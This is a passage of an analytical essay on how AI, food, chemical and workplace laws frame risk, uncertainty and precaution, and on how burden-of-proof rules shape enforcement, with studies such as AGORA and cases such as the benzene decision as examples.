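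Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the views of 272 experts, who rated 14 sectors of the economy over three survey rounds. The experts rated finance the most vulnerable sector for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any group of risks mention finance. As Hung and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that American banks use AI without supervision, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, including ordinary banking law. They also say that short treatment could be a deliberate choice to stay flexible or a symbolic gesture, and that you can't tell which from length alone.

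The scores have a more basic limit for studying framing, because "risk" here means a topic. A statute could ban a model if the probability of a mass-casualty attack exceeds a set level, or ban it until the developer can rule such an attack out, and it would score 3 for weapons and mass harm either way.

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, examines 147 AI-related enactments by Congress between January 2020 and March 2025 and finds that about twice as many address risks as address harms. But CSET uses "risk" in yet another sense in AGORA, to mean a feature that makes a system more or less dangerous, such as bias or poor security, while a "harm" is the result in the world. The finding therefore doesn't mean that Congress prefers to write in terms of probability.

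Most of those enactments commission studies, fund research, assess systems or bring people together, and very few set performance requirements. Many come from annual defence bills. Like the agencies in Phutane's sample, which asked the public for help, Congress mostly responded to limited knowledge by gathering more of it. Congress seems rarely to have restricted a product until its maker supplied the knowledge.

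### Word counts in the EU, the US and China

Other researchers have counted words. Prenga (2024), in *AI regulation in the EU, the US and China*, compared the EU's AI Act, the American executive order on AI of October 2023, and an English translation of China's 2023 measures on generative AI. "Risk" is the fourth most frequent word in the AI Act, appearing 594 times. Words about national institutions and security are prominent in the American order, while risk and security rarely come up in the Chinese text. Prenga concludes that the EU stresses risk and the protection of its market, the US stresses national security and technological leadership, and China stresses state-led innovation.

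The AI Act has 88,814 words, the American order 22,081 and the Chinese measures 1,901. Prenga allows for these differences in length by giving each word's share of the ten most frequent words. In the AI Act, "risk" has a 9% share by this measure but makes up only about 0.7% of the whole text. The tenth most frequent word in the Chinese measures occurs just 13 times, so Prenga's comparison of the 100 most frequent words in each document must rely partly on words that occur there only a few times.

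Prenga also counted "risk" and "risks" separately, to keep the noun apart from adjectives such as "high-risk". "Risk" appears about 6.7 times per 1,000 words in the AI Act and "risks" about three times in the American order, but these figures aren't comparable because each leaves out the other form.

A large part of the 594 occurrences probably comes from the phrase "high-risk", since "high" occurs 476 times in the AI Act. In the Act, that phrase is mostly a legal label rather than a statement about probability, and a lawyer can apply it to hiring software without knowing how often the software makes mistakes.

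Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, compared the AI Act with four executive orders that President Trump issued in January and July 2025. The Act's distinctive words include "high-risk", "provider" and "conformity", while those of the orders include "national", "promote" and "support". By then the government had repealed the 2023 order that Prenga analysed. The word "risks" was distinctive of that order, but it is not among the terms Nizza highlights for the new ones. This suggests that a claim about how "the US" frames AI can go out of date within two years.

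Nizza's oddest result is that "shall", the classic word for a legal duty, scores 0.71 in the American orders and only 0.36 in the AI Act, even though the Act is much stricter on companies. The scores come from a method called TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a weight that is higher for words found in fewer texts. The method suits large collections. With only two texts and the default settings of the software Nizza used, the weight is either 1, for a word in both texts, or about 1.4, for a word in one. The result is close to a plain word count, rescaled so that the squares of each text's scores add up to 1. "Shall" therefore accounts for about half of that total in the orders and 13% in the Act.

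Nizza explains that "shall" in the orders conveys the president's instructions to officials. That seems right, so the most frequent command word in the American texts imposes almost nothing on AI companies. Nizza adds that the EU text often avoids such words and uses definitions and technical requirements instead. A simpler explanation is that EU drafters write "shall" in articles and "should" in recitals, and the AI Act has 180 recitals. Counting recitals together with articles makes the Act look less binding than it is.

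Nizza also reports that the language used about both sets of rules is mostly positive. However, Nizza asked four chatbots to assess the texts and ran a sentiment program on their answers, so the scores describe the chatbots' commentary rather than the wording of the laws.

Reading documents in full avoids some of these problems. Ulnicane and colleagues studied 49 policy documents on AI that governments, international organisations, think tanks and others in the EU and the US published between 2016 and 2018. Six team members coded each document for the problem it diagnosed and the remedy it proposed. Many of the documents blamed the dominance of a few large companies and called on the state both to promote AI and to guarantee protection against its dangers, a combination that a word list would have missed. The coders met regularly to compare results, which helps a team settle on one reading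 but doesn't show how often they would have agreed working alone. The documents also predate every AI law now in force, and the team excluded those on a single sector, so the findings concern political rhetoric rather than legal duties.

### How often EU law names precaution

The best-known legal framing of uncertainty is the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty does not bar protective measures. *Precaution and innovation* (2020), from the EU-funded research project RECIPES, counted 135 EU legal acts from 2000 to 2019 that used the term "precautionary principle", of which 94 were still in force in July 2019.

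RECIPES also recorded where the precautionary principle appeared in the 94 acts, which none of the AI studies did systematically. Only 27 acts (29%) mention it in their provisions. Another 63% mention it only in the recitals, and 8% in the annexes. Recitals aren't binding, so the phrase has no legal force of its own in most of these acts, and counting all 94 would overstate the number with a binding reference more than threefold. Even among the 27, few explain how an authority should apply the principle in the situation the act covers.

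The count can also be too low because, as RECIPES notes, many acts apply the precautionary principle without naming it. An act could be strongly precautionary without using the word, for example by keeping a product off the market until its maker proves it safe.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same total. RECIPES calls 135 acts relatively modest for the period. A publication from the think tank MCC Brussels cites the figure while arguing that a precautionary outlook has come to "infuse" EU institutions and slows development. The number supports neither view without a comparison. The EU adopts more than a thousand legal acts a year, so 135 over two decades is under 1%, but a large share of EU acts are routine decisions that nobody would expect to include the principle. A better comparison would be with the number of acts on health, safety and the environment.

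### Searching two articles by hand

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk, and Article 93 covers the measures that the European Commission can request from a model's provider. These two articles illustrate what a word search finds and what it misses. The first list below is the one Phutane used, and the second is a stricter list of words that refer to missing knowledge.

| Search | Article 3(2) | Article 93 |
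|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words in the Loughran-McDonald dictionary | "risk", "probability" | "may" three times, "risk" three times |
| "Uncertain", "unknown", "unclear", "precaution" | No match | No match |

The dictionary flags Article 3(2) as a passage about uncertainty, but the article is a clear example of risk framing. The finance scholars had good reason to include "risk" and "probability" in the dictionary. In a company's annual report, these words usually introduce something that might go wrong, but Article 3(2) uses them in a definition.

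All six matches in Article 93 are misleading. "May" gives the Commission and its AI Office permission to act, rather than expressing doubt as it does in "the model may fail". "Risk" appears only within "systemic risk", a term the Act defines elsewhere. A careful coder would discard all six after reading the sentences, as Phutane presumably did with many other matches.

However, reading the matches doesn't reveal passages the search missed. The words in Article 93 that matter most for enforcement are its evidence threshold, "serious and substantiated concern", and none of them is on either list. The stricter list correctly shows that neither article mentions missing knowledge, but it gives the definition and the threshold the same score of zero.

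Some legal effects don't depend on any particular word. Carey points out that the Act responds to uncertainty without stating it. A coder would notice this only by connecting the computing threshold in one article with the duties in another.

A more useful coding scheme would have coders ask four things about each passage: whether it is in an article or a recital, whom it addresses, whether it treats the harm as something that can be estimated, and whether a duty or power depends on the answer. Under this scheme, Article 3(2) is a binding definition that uses risk framing, and Article 93 gives the Commission a power that depends on evidence of a concern. Language models could probably do much of this coding, but someone would first need to compare their answers with lawyers' answers to these questions, preferably on more than six documents.

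### From wording to enforcement

None of these studies compares the wording of a law with what regulators later did under it. The closest is a forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, which scores governance texts on how they treat various risks. It finds provisions with enforcement in only 2% of the combinations of text and risk, nearly all of them in the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Under these provisions a regulator could impose a penalty, but the post doesn't track whether any has.

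To study the link between framing and enforcement properly, a researcher would need pairs of laws that cover similar harms, one framed around risk and the other around uncertainty. The researcher could compare how much evidence regulators had when they opened a case, how long they took, and how often courts overturned their decisions. The researcher would also have to control for other differences, such as staffing, because a regulator with 200 staff will bring more cases than one with 20, regardless of the law's wording. Legislators may also choose uncertainty framing for harms that already frighten the public, so strict enforcement could result from that fear rather than the wording.

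AI law has too few cases so far. The European Commission has had its powers over general-purpose AI models only since August 2026, and most duties for high-risk systems have yet to start. EU law on food, chemicals and pesticides has a much longer record. Authorities there have worked with both kinds of wording for more than two decades, and companies have repeatedly challenged their decisions in court.

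## Precaution and risk assessment in EU law

The older EU laws on food, chemicals and the environment usually frame uncertainty through the precautionary principle. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015) traces it to West German air pollution law of the 1970s, where lawyers called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle. Governments added it to the EU treaties at Maastricht in 1992. Under EU law, an authority that wants to rely on precaution must first assess the risk, although opponents call the principle unscientific and tend to see it as the opposite of risk assessment.

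### Where the principle comes from

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012 version) lists the precautionary principle among the foundations of environmental policy but does not define it. It also requires the EU to consider the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting.

Article 191 covers only the environment, but EU judges have extended the precautionary principle to health and consumer safety. In *Artegodan* (2002), which Bourguignon quotes, the EU's lower court called precaution a general principle of EU law that requires authorities to prevent "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put those interests ahead of economic ones. Ferri, in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, agrees that precaution has this status but finds parts of its structure still unclear.

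The fullest official account is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which the member states' ministers had requested in 1999. The guidance is non-binding and allows precaution only if someone has identified a possible harmful effect and a scientific evaluation has left the risk too uncertain to determine. Politicians then decide whether to act. They may fund research, warn the public, ban the product or do nothing.

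Suppose that rats fed a new sweetener develop liver damage, and nobody can tell whether people would at the amounts found in soft drinks. If the authority acts, the Commission expects its measure to meet these conditions:

1. The measure is proportionate to the level of protection the EU has chosen, and does not aim at zero risk. A ban goes too far if a limit on the amount in each drink would protect people well enough, though the Commission accepts that a ban is sometimes the only possible response.
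2. It does not discriminate. The authority cannot restrict an imported sweetener and ignore a European one with the same test results.
3. It is consistent with measures for products that scientists understand better. If a limit applies to an additive known to damage the liver, the uncertain sweetener should face something comparable.
4. The authority has compared the benefits and costs of acting and not acting. The comparison includes non-economic matters such as public acceptance, and health weighs more than money.
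5. The authority reviews the measure as the science develops.
6. The measure can make somebody, such as the manufacturer, responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission notes that the general principles in this list, from proportionality to review, apply to every measure against a risk. An authority relying on precaution may therefore act before the risk assessment is complete, but it must still follow these principles. Trade concerns probably explain much of this strictness. The EU had lost a World Trade Organization case about hormone-treated beef in 1998, and the Commission wanted to show that it would not use precaution to disguise protectionism.

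The conditions for precautionary measures still leave much undefined. Proportionality depends on a "chosen level of protection", which politicians set and rarely express as a number. The threshold for acting, "reasonable grounds for concern", is hardly more precise.

*Regulation (EC) No 178/2002*, usually called the General Food Law, turned part of this guidance into a binding power. Under Article 7, authorities may adopt provisional measures if they have assessed the available information and found a possible harm to health, but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be proportionate and no more restrictive of trade than the chosen level of protection requires, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

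Article 7 is a clear example of uncertainty framing because the power it grants depends on a lack of knowledge. But the article uses "may", so it does not oblige anyone to act. The same regulation defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of a harmful health effect, which is close to the AI Act's definition. Food law therefore uses risk framing by default and uncertainty framing only when scientists cannot complete the risk estimate.

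### Why assessment comes first

A risk assessment in EU food law has four steps. Scientists identify the hazard, work out how the harm varies with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people consume, and combine the results into an estimate of the risk. For the sweetener, they can identify the hazard and perhaps estimate consumption, but they can't work out how the harm varies with the dose. The Commission wants them to attempt all four steps before anyone invokes precaution, and to report which step they could not complete and why.

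Scientists also handle uncertainty cautiously within an assessment. If 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day did rats no harm, they typically divide by 100, a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another ten for differences among people. The daily limit for people is then 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The Commission treats this as ordinary risk assessment. It uses "precaution" for cases where scientists cannot identify a harmless dose and officials have to decide without one.

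This order makes sense because, until somebody has reviewed the evidence, an authority can't know whether the answer is missing or whether it just hasn't read the studies. A written assessment also gives courts and trading partners something to check. The Court of Justice requires the same order. In a 2004 case about breakfast cereal with added vitamins, it held that a government relying on precaution must first identify the possible harm to health, then assess the risk comprehensively using the most reliable data.

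A precautionary measure should also end with an assessment, because Article 7 allows the measure only while the authority waits for the information needed for a fuller assessment. In the meantime, officials don't need a scientific consensus. The Commission tells them to take account of a minority scientific opinion if the scientists who hold it are credible.

None of these texts specifies how thorough the first assessment must be, so the courts have had to decide the minimum evidence required.

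### Prevention and hazard-based bans

Precaution is easy to confuse with other reasons for restricting a product. A sweetener, for example, could prompt any of four regulatory responses, depending on what scientists know about it and which rule applies.

| Approach | What the authority knows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk-based rule | The harmful dose, and that people consume far less | Allow the sweetener up to a limit |
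| Prevention | The harmful dose, and that many people exceed it | Cut consumption before people fall ill |
| Precaution | Rats suffered liver damage, but nobody can calculate a safe dose for people | Restrict it provisionally while research continues |
| Hazard-based ban | The sweetener damages genetic material | Refuse it, however little people would consume |

Article 191 lists prevention and precaution as separate principles. Bourguignon explains that prevention applies to harms whose effects and probabilities are known. Both principles allow an authority to act before anyone is hurt, so acting early does not by itself make a rule precautionary.

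A hazard-based ban depends on the harm a substance can cause, regardless of how many people would come into contact with it. EU pesticide law, for example, bars approval of active substances classified as known or presumed causes of heritable mutations. When scientists are quite certain that a substance causes these mutations, the ban has little to do with missing knowledge. The ban is also permanent, unlike a measure under Article 7. Legislators may still choose a hazard-based rule out of precaution, for instance because they distrust estimates of how much farm workers inhale.

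Under a hazard-based ban such as the pesticide rule, a manufacturer can dispute the classification of its substance, but proof that exposure is low doesn't help. Under Article 7 of the General Food Law, the same proof could show that no real uncertainty remains. The criticism that precaution is based on hazard rather than risk is therefore fair for the pesticide rule but much weaker for food law.

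### Weak and strong precaution

Scholars often arrange versions of the precautionary principle from weak to strong. In the weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the moderate version, uncertainty justifies action against a sufficiently serious threat. In the strong version, an activity is forbidden until those who want to carry it out show that it is safe.

The weak version of the precautionary principle rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, but it is compatible with almost any policy. The strong version requires proof that a product is safe, and nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version, taken literally, would forbid every course of action, including regulation. Keeping a new medicine off the market, for example, may also lead to deaths.

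Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, used this scale to find out what EU institutions do in practice. They searched the EU's legal database for the term "precautionary principle" and found 72 directives and regulations, 41 decisions and 109 judgments. As in the larger RECIPES count, most of the legislation named the principle only in the recitals. They then chose 15 cases for their variety and relevance and rated each on three attributes:

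- the severity of the potential harm
- the standard of evidence, or how much reason for concern an authority needs before it acts
- the nature of the action, from research and codes of practice to a ban, and whether anyone must review it

| Rating | Legislation | Decisions and judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Release of genetically modified organisms; their movement across borders; pesticide machinery | None |
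| Moderate to strong | None | Ban on exports of British beef |
| Moderate | Hazardous substances in electronics; General Food Law; alien species in fish farming | None |
| Weak to moderate | None | Dutch limits on creosote, a wood preservative |
| Weak | Offshore oil and gas safety; food flavourings | Austrian ban on genetically modified crops; antimicrobial treatment of poultry; Danish rules on fruit juice; German rules on mineral wool; Dutch rules on breakfast cereal |

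Garnett and Parsons conclude that legislators applied the precautionary principle inconsistently and often departed from the Commission's guidance, while courts applied it more consistently and followed the guidance more closely. For example, the 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms requires a company to complete satisfactory field tests before it can sell one, while the 2013 directive on offshore drilling lets an operator stop reducing the risk of an accident once the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

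The finding about judges is weaker. Only four of the seven cases in the last column are court judgments, and the other three are decisions by the Commission or the Council, where national ministers meet. Garnett and Parsons attribute the one strict judgment to the severity of the harm, since British beef could transmit a fatal brain disease. But the Commission was on the winning side in all four. The Court upheld its beef ban and rejected three attempts by national governments to impose stricter rules. Four cases are too few to tell whether the judges were consistent about precaution or just tougher on governments that obstruct trade than on EU institutions.

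Some of the ratings are also doubtful. Garnett and Parsons list the poultry decision as the rejection of a ban, but the Council had rejected a Commission proposal to allow antimicrobial washes, so the washes remained unauthorised. That looks more like strong precaution than weak. They rate the flavourings regulation as weak precaution because it requires firm evidence of harm, yet certain flavourings need a risk assessment before anyone may use them, and the Commission's guidance describes prior approval as a way of applying precaution. Garnett and Parsons acknowledge that a single scale can oversimplify, but they do not report how often a second reader would have given the same ratings.

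Syngenta, which makes pesticides and seeds, supported the research. According to Cranfield University, where both researchers worked, the company invited the study and insisted on complete academic freedom. At the time, Syngenta was challenging the Commission's restrictions on one of its insecticides in court, so it had an interest in evidence that EU institutions apply precaution inconsistently. That interest doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it is a reason to check the ratings against the published laws.

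### What the label predicts

Naming the precautionary principle does not necessarily make a law strict. The EU names it often, and the best-known test of whether it also regulates more strictly than the United States is *The Reality of Precaution* (2010), in which Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared how the two regulate 100 risks. As Garnett and Parsons summarise the result, both were selective in their use of precaution, and neither was consistently more precautionary than the other.

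David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* found that the EU had generally become more precautionary and the United States less so, with exceptions on both sides. The two findings may be compatible, because Vogel described a trend across the issues he chose, which does not require Europe to be stricter on every risk. A different choice of issues could also explain some of the disagreement.

American regulators can act on uncertainty without invoking the precautionary principle. In 1999 they advised blood banks to turn away people who had spent six months or more in Britain during its epidemic of mad cow disease, before anyone had confirmed that the human form could spread through blood. The United States also requires companies to get approval before selling a new medicine, a requirement the European Commission counts as precaution in the EU.

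The label is therefore a poor guide to any particular law. In the Garnett and Parsons sample, the principle's name appears in both a strict approval system and a cost test for oil companies. However, Garnett and Parsons found the laws by searching for the term, so they cannot show whether laws that name the principle are stricter on average than laws that don't. Wiener and colleagues compared jurisdictions, so their result doesn't settle that either. The evidence a law requires, the measures it allows and who has to supply the missing knowledge are better guides to how strict it will be.

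### Is the AI Act precautionary?

Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that EU digital law has moved away from precaution. They examine the AI Act together with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. They find elements of precaution in the AI Act's prohibited practices and in its technical threshold for models with systemic risk. Otherwise, they argue, digital law judges risk by constitutional values, such as privacy, equality and democracy, and not by scientific evidence. They describe three changes:

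- Companies have taken over much of the assessment. A drug maker also runs its own trials, but a public agency evaluates the results before the drug goes on sale. In digital law the company usually assesses itself, and authorities step in later.
- The harms are harder to measure. An inspector can count micrograms of a pollutant in a cubic metre of air, but there is no agreed unit for damage to democracy.
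- The usual remedy is an adjustment, such as monitoring for bias or a new transparency report. Precautionary law more often leads to a ban or a binding limit.

They attribute these changes partly to an imbalance of power. Large technology firms hold the data and expertise, so the EU uses fundamental rights as a basis for asserting public authority over them. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, had already made a similar argument about the Commission's original proposal for the Act, whose risk levels they saw as based more on rights than on empirical knowledge.

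The contrast between science and values is useful but overstated. The Commission's guidance on precaution already treats the acceptable level of risk as a political question, so values have always decided part of the outcome. Evidence also matters when rights are at stake. The share of qualified applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects is an empirical fact, even if judges have to decide how much error the law tolerates. The systemic-risk rules also cover harms such as biological attacks, which are as physical as those from contaminated food. The description of authorities as reactive is more accurate. Even with the Commission's new testing powers, developers don't need its approval before a release.

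*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* gives precaution a larger role than Vargas and De Gregorio do. It treats the bans as an application of the precautionary principle, because the EU prohibits uses such as social scoring before harm occurs. It associates proportionality with the lower tiers, where duties increase with risk. Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, since Vargas and De Gregorio also find precaution in the bans.

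Both readings may overstate the role of precaution in the bans. One test is whether better knowledge would change the rule. If researchers could predict every effect of social scoring, the EU would probably still prohibit it, because it objects to the practice itself. The prohibition on exploiting vulnerable people requires evidence, because it covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Neither rule depends on scientific uncertainty. The ban on inferring workers' emotions comes closer to doing so, because the recitals cite doubts about whether the technology works. Yet the same software is legal for medical or safety reasons, which suggests that lawmakers weighed purposes as well as evidence.

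The computing threshold passes the test more easily. As Carey pointed out, lawmakers lacked a measure of harm. The threshold stands in for one, so better measurements would give them a reason to replace it. Like hazard-based rules, it responds to what a model may be able to do, not to how likely anyone is to misuse it. The Act as a whole has mixed results on Garnett and Parsons's three attributes.

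| Part of the AI Act | Potential harm | Evidence of harm needed before the rule applies | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Serious | Usually none; for some practices, that significant harm is likely | Ban |
| Models with systemic risk | Large-scale | None about the individual model if it passes the computing threshold | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents |
| High-risk systems | Significant | None if the use is on the list, though some providers can argue that their system poses no significant risk | Conditions on sale |
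| Most other systems | Minor | Not applicable | Few or no duties |

The systemic-risk rules would be strongly precautionary in their evidence threshold, which is very low, but weak or moderate in the duties they impose, which are fairly mild. The most severe restrictions on developers, such as a recall, come later and need more justification. This is nearly the reverse of Article 7 of the General Food Law, which lets an authority take a product off the shelves because the uncertainty persists. The AI Act has no equivalent general power to impose provisional restrictions while the science develops.

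Judges could still use precaution to interpret the Act, because general principles of EU law apply even where a statute doesn't mention them. The *Artegodan* formula covers public health, safety and the environment, so the Commission could plausibly rely on it to justify restricting a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues from the Court's health cases that the precautionary principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that could cause irreversible damage.

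A regulator concerned about discrimination would have a harder time, since the formula doesn't mention fundamental rights and a court would have to extend it. Gulotta, in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, would prefer to apply precaution to the innovation process more broadly, not just to interpreting the rules. That would probably require legislation. At present, the principle is easiest to apply to AI harms that most resemble those from food and chemicals.

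## Burden of proof in chemical, pesticide and workplace law

A power to act under uncertainty does not settle who has to produce the missing evidence or who loses if nobody can. Lawyers use "burden of proof" for both, but the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished them in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a special education case. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence, and the burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The standard of proof is a separate matter of how strong the evidence has to be. In most civil cases it is "more likely than not", and in criminal cases "beyond reasonable doubt".

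Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years, claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. A judge found the two sides' evidence equally convincing and awarded the benefits under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which decided ties in the claimant's favor. Ondecko lost the award on the same evidence after the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Court rejected it because American administrative law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever proposes a rule or order, unless a statute provides otherwise.

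Courts mostly don't look for evidence themselves. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that the burden of proof therefore also divides the work of gathering evidence between the parties, since a plaintiff who bears the burden loses if neither side produces any.

### Three thousand tests without an accident

Evenly balanced evidence, as in Ondecko's case, may be unusual in court, but it is normal for rare accidents. Suppose a company has charged a new type of battery 3,000 times without a fire, and the law treats more than one fire in 10,000 charges as unacceptable.

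If every charge has the same probability p of starting a fire, and the charges are independent, the chance of n charges without a fire is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the fire rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

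With 3,000 clean charges, the company can show that the rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean charges. The regulator can't prove that the rate is above one in 10,000 either. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, a clean run of 3,000 would happen 74% of the time, so the run gives no reason to think the rate is higher. The regulator would need two fires, because one would be unsurprising at the permitted rate.

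So whoever bears the burden of proof loses. With the same 3,000 test results, the company can't sell the battery if it has to show that the rate is acceptable, but it can keep selling if the regulator has to show that the rate is unacceptable.

A lower standard of proof can break the deadlock, though not in a very satisfying way, because the result can depend on the analyst's assumptions. To judge whether the rate is "more likely than not" below one in 10,000, an analyst needs a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. An analyst who starts by treating every rate from zero to one as equally likely will find a 26% chance that the battery meets the limit, so the regulator wins. One who gives equal weight to each factor of ten, starting at one in a million, will put the chance at about 83%, so the company wins.

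### Why risk framing might help sellers

This arithmetic is the basis of the main argument that risk framing weakens enforcement.

1. A law that uses risk framing makes action depend on an estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is.
2. Somebody has to produce that estimate.
3. Unless the law provides otherwise, that is the party who wants to change the current situation.
4. If companies may sell a product without prior approval, the current situation is that the product is on sale, and the party who wants a change is the regulator.

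It follows that when the evidence is too thin for an estimate, the product stays on sale. Sellers would then benefit from risk framing even if legislators meant to be neutral. Each premise is plausible but has exceptions, and a case about benzene tests most of the premises.

### The benzene decision

Benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia at high concentrations. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. OSHA had plenty of evidence of harm well above 10 ppm but very little at or below it. The best evidence at those levels was a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers, three of whom had died of leukaemia when the expected number was 0.2. The three had apparently been exposed to no more than 2 to 9 ppm. Chance alone would produce three or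 more deaths in roughly one such group out of 900. But Dow's researchers declined to attribute the deaths to benzene, because the three had probably worked with other carcinogens elsewhere and no leukaemia deaths were found among workers with much heavier exposure.

For any carcinogen, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it then set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet. This way of framing uncertainty put the burden of proof on employers. The statute seemed to support OSHA, since it required the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers material harm.

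In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against OSHA by five votes to four. Four justices relied on the statute's definition of a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. They reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes people to a significant risk, so OSHA had to find such a risk before it could tighten its limit on benzene exposure. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given the agency too much power.

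The passage on the burden of proof had even less support, as only three justices signed the statement that OSHA had to prove a significant risk at 10 ppm by the "more likely than not" standard. A fourth, Justice Powell, joined the part that faulted OSHA for making industry prove a safe level. Lower courts have nevertheless applied the requirement ever since, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a free-market legal group, still presented it as the governing test four decades later.

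Congress had not clearly written risk framing into the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The justices read it in, partly because they doubted that Congress had meant to give OSHA such power over American industry when a government list of suspected workplace carcinogens had 2,415 entries. A corpus study of the statute would have missed the test that decided the case.

The benzene decision supports the premise that risk framing requires an estimate, but the estimate can be loose. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. OSHA could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and deciding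 which risks were significant was largely a matter of policy.

OSHA might have won even with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life that is 15 deaths, or one in 2,000, about half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA could have called that risk significant, but it rejected the calculation and argued that it didn't need one.

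Justice Marshall, for the four dissenters, replied that nobody could yet calculate the size of the risk even roughly, and that the ruling left workers to bear the consequences of medical uncertainty. This is the strongest reason to worry about requiring an estimate, because if nobody can produce one, the requirement decides the case for one side.

### What happened to OSHA's rules afterwards

In 1987 OSHA reissued its 1 ppm limit for benzene. It estimated that about 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 ppm for 45 years would die of leukaemia as a result, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. Both figures were far above Stevens's one in a thousand. At least for benzene, Marshall was too pessimistic about whether the agency could ever meet the burden, but the stricter limit came nine years later than OSHA had planned.

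Where harm was common and well documented, the new test was not much of an obstacle. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust without requiring the agency to weigh costs against benefits. Cotton dust causes a disabling lung disease, which a Senate committee had noted affected as many as 30% of workers in some mill rooms.

OSHA had more trouble where it knew less. According to a Justice Department brief, medical experts agreed that the dust in cottonseed mills had biological effects similar to those of the dust in textile mills, but the Secretary of Labor applied the significant-risk test and found too little evidence to justify lowering the exposure limits. In 1989 OSHA tried to save time by issuing limits for 428 substances in one rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because the agency hadn't shown a significant risk for each substance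 separately.

These cases fit the argument that the burden matters most when evidence is scarce. They don't show how much of OSHA's slowness came from the burden, since budgets and changes of government also affected its work. *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, a comment on the appeal ruling in the benzene case, notes that judges had previously eased the burden on agencies by making allowances for missing data. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances* calls the Supreme Court's decision a "major setback" for the agency.

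Stevens suggested that OSHA could work around the lack of data by setting a limit it could justify and requiring employers to monitor the air and provide medical examinations even where exposure was below that limit. If workers fell ill, the agency would have grounds to tighten the limit. Employers would then bear part of the burden of production, while OSHA kept the burden of persuasion. The experts on cottonseed dust unanimously recommended medical checks, both to gather such evidence and to protect workers who were especially susceptible. The drawback is that the evidence would come from people who had already been exposed.

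### Does the party seeking change always bear the burden?

American courts usually put the burden on whoever seeks change. In *Schaffer* the justices called exceptions that place the entire burden on the other side "extremely rare" unless Congress has provided for them. They also remarked that very few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced, which is when the burden decides the outcome. That remark concerned hearings about individual children, where teachers and experts can usually tell the judge a good deal. It may not apply to product safety, where even thousands of tests can leave a question about rare harm open, as the battery example shows. The burden also matters before any hearing, because a regulator that expects to lose may not bring a case.

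Congress reversed the usual rule for pesticides. A footnote in the benzene opinion cites an appeals court ruling that manufacturers must establish a pesticide's continued safety even after the government has registered it. This is the exception that the third premise allows for. Where legislators have written such a rule, the seller bears the burden even when the product is already on sale, so the conclusion that thin evidence favours the seller doesn't hold.

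The burden of proof is harder to meet when the other side holds the evidence. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that it was unfair to make them prove facts that only the school knew. The justices accepted that schools have an advantage but noted that parents could examine the records and obtain an independent evaluation. A regulator that bears the burden is also in a much weaker position if it can't demand the company's test results.

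### No data, no market

In most cases European consumers must show that a product is dangerous, according to the EU's official summary of the Commission's guidance on precaution. The exceptions it lists are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale.

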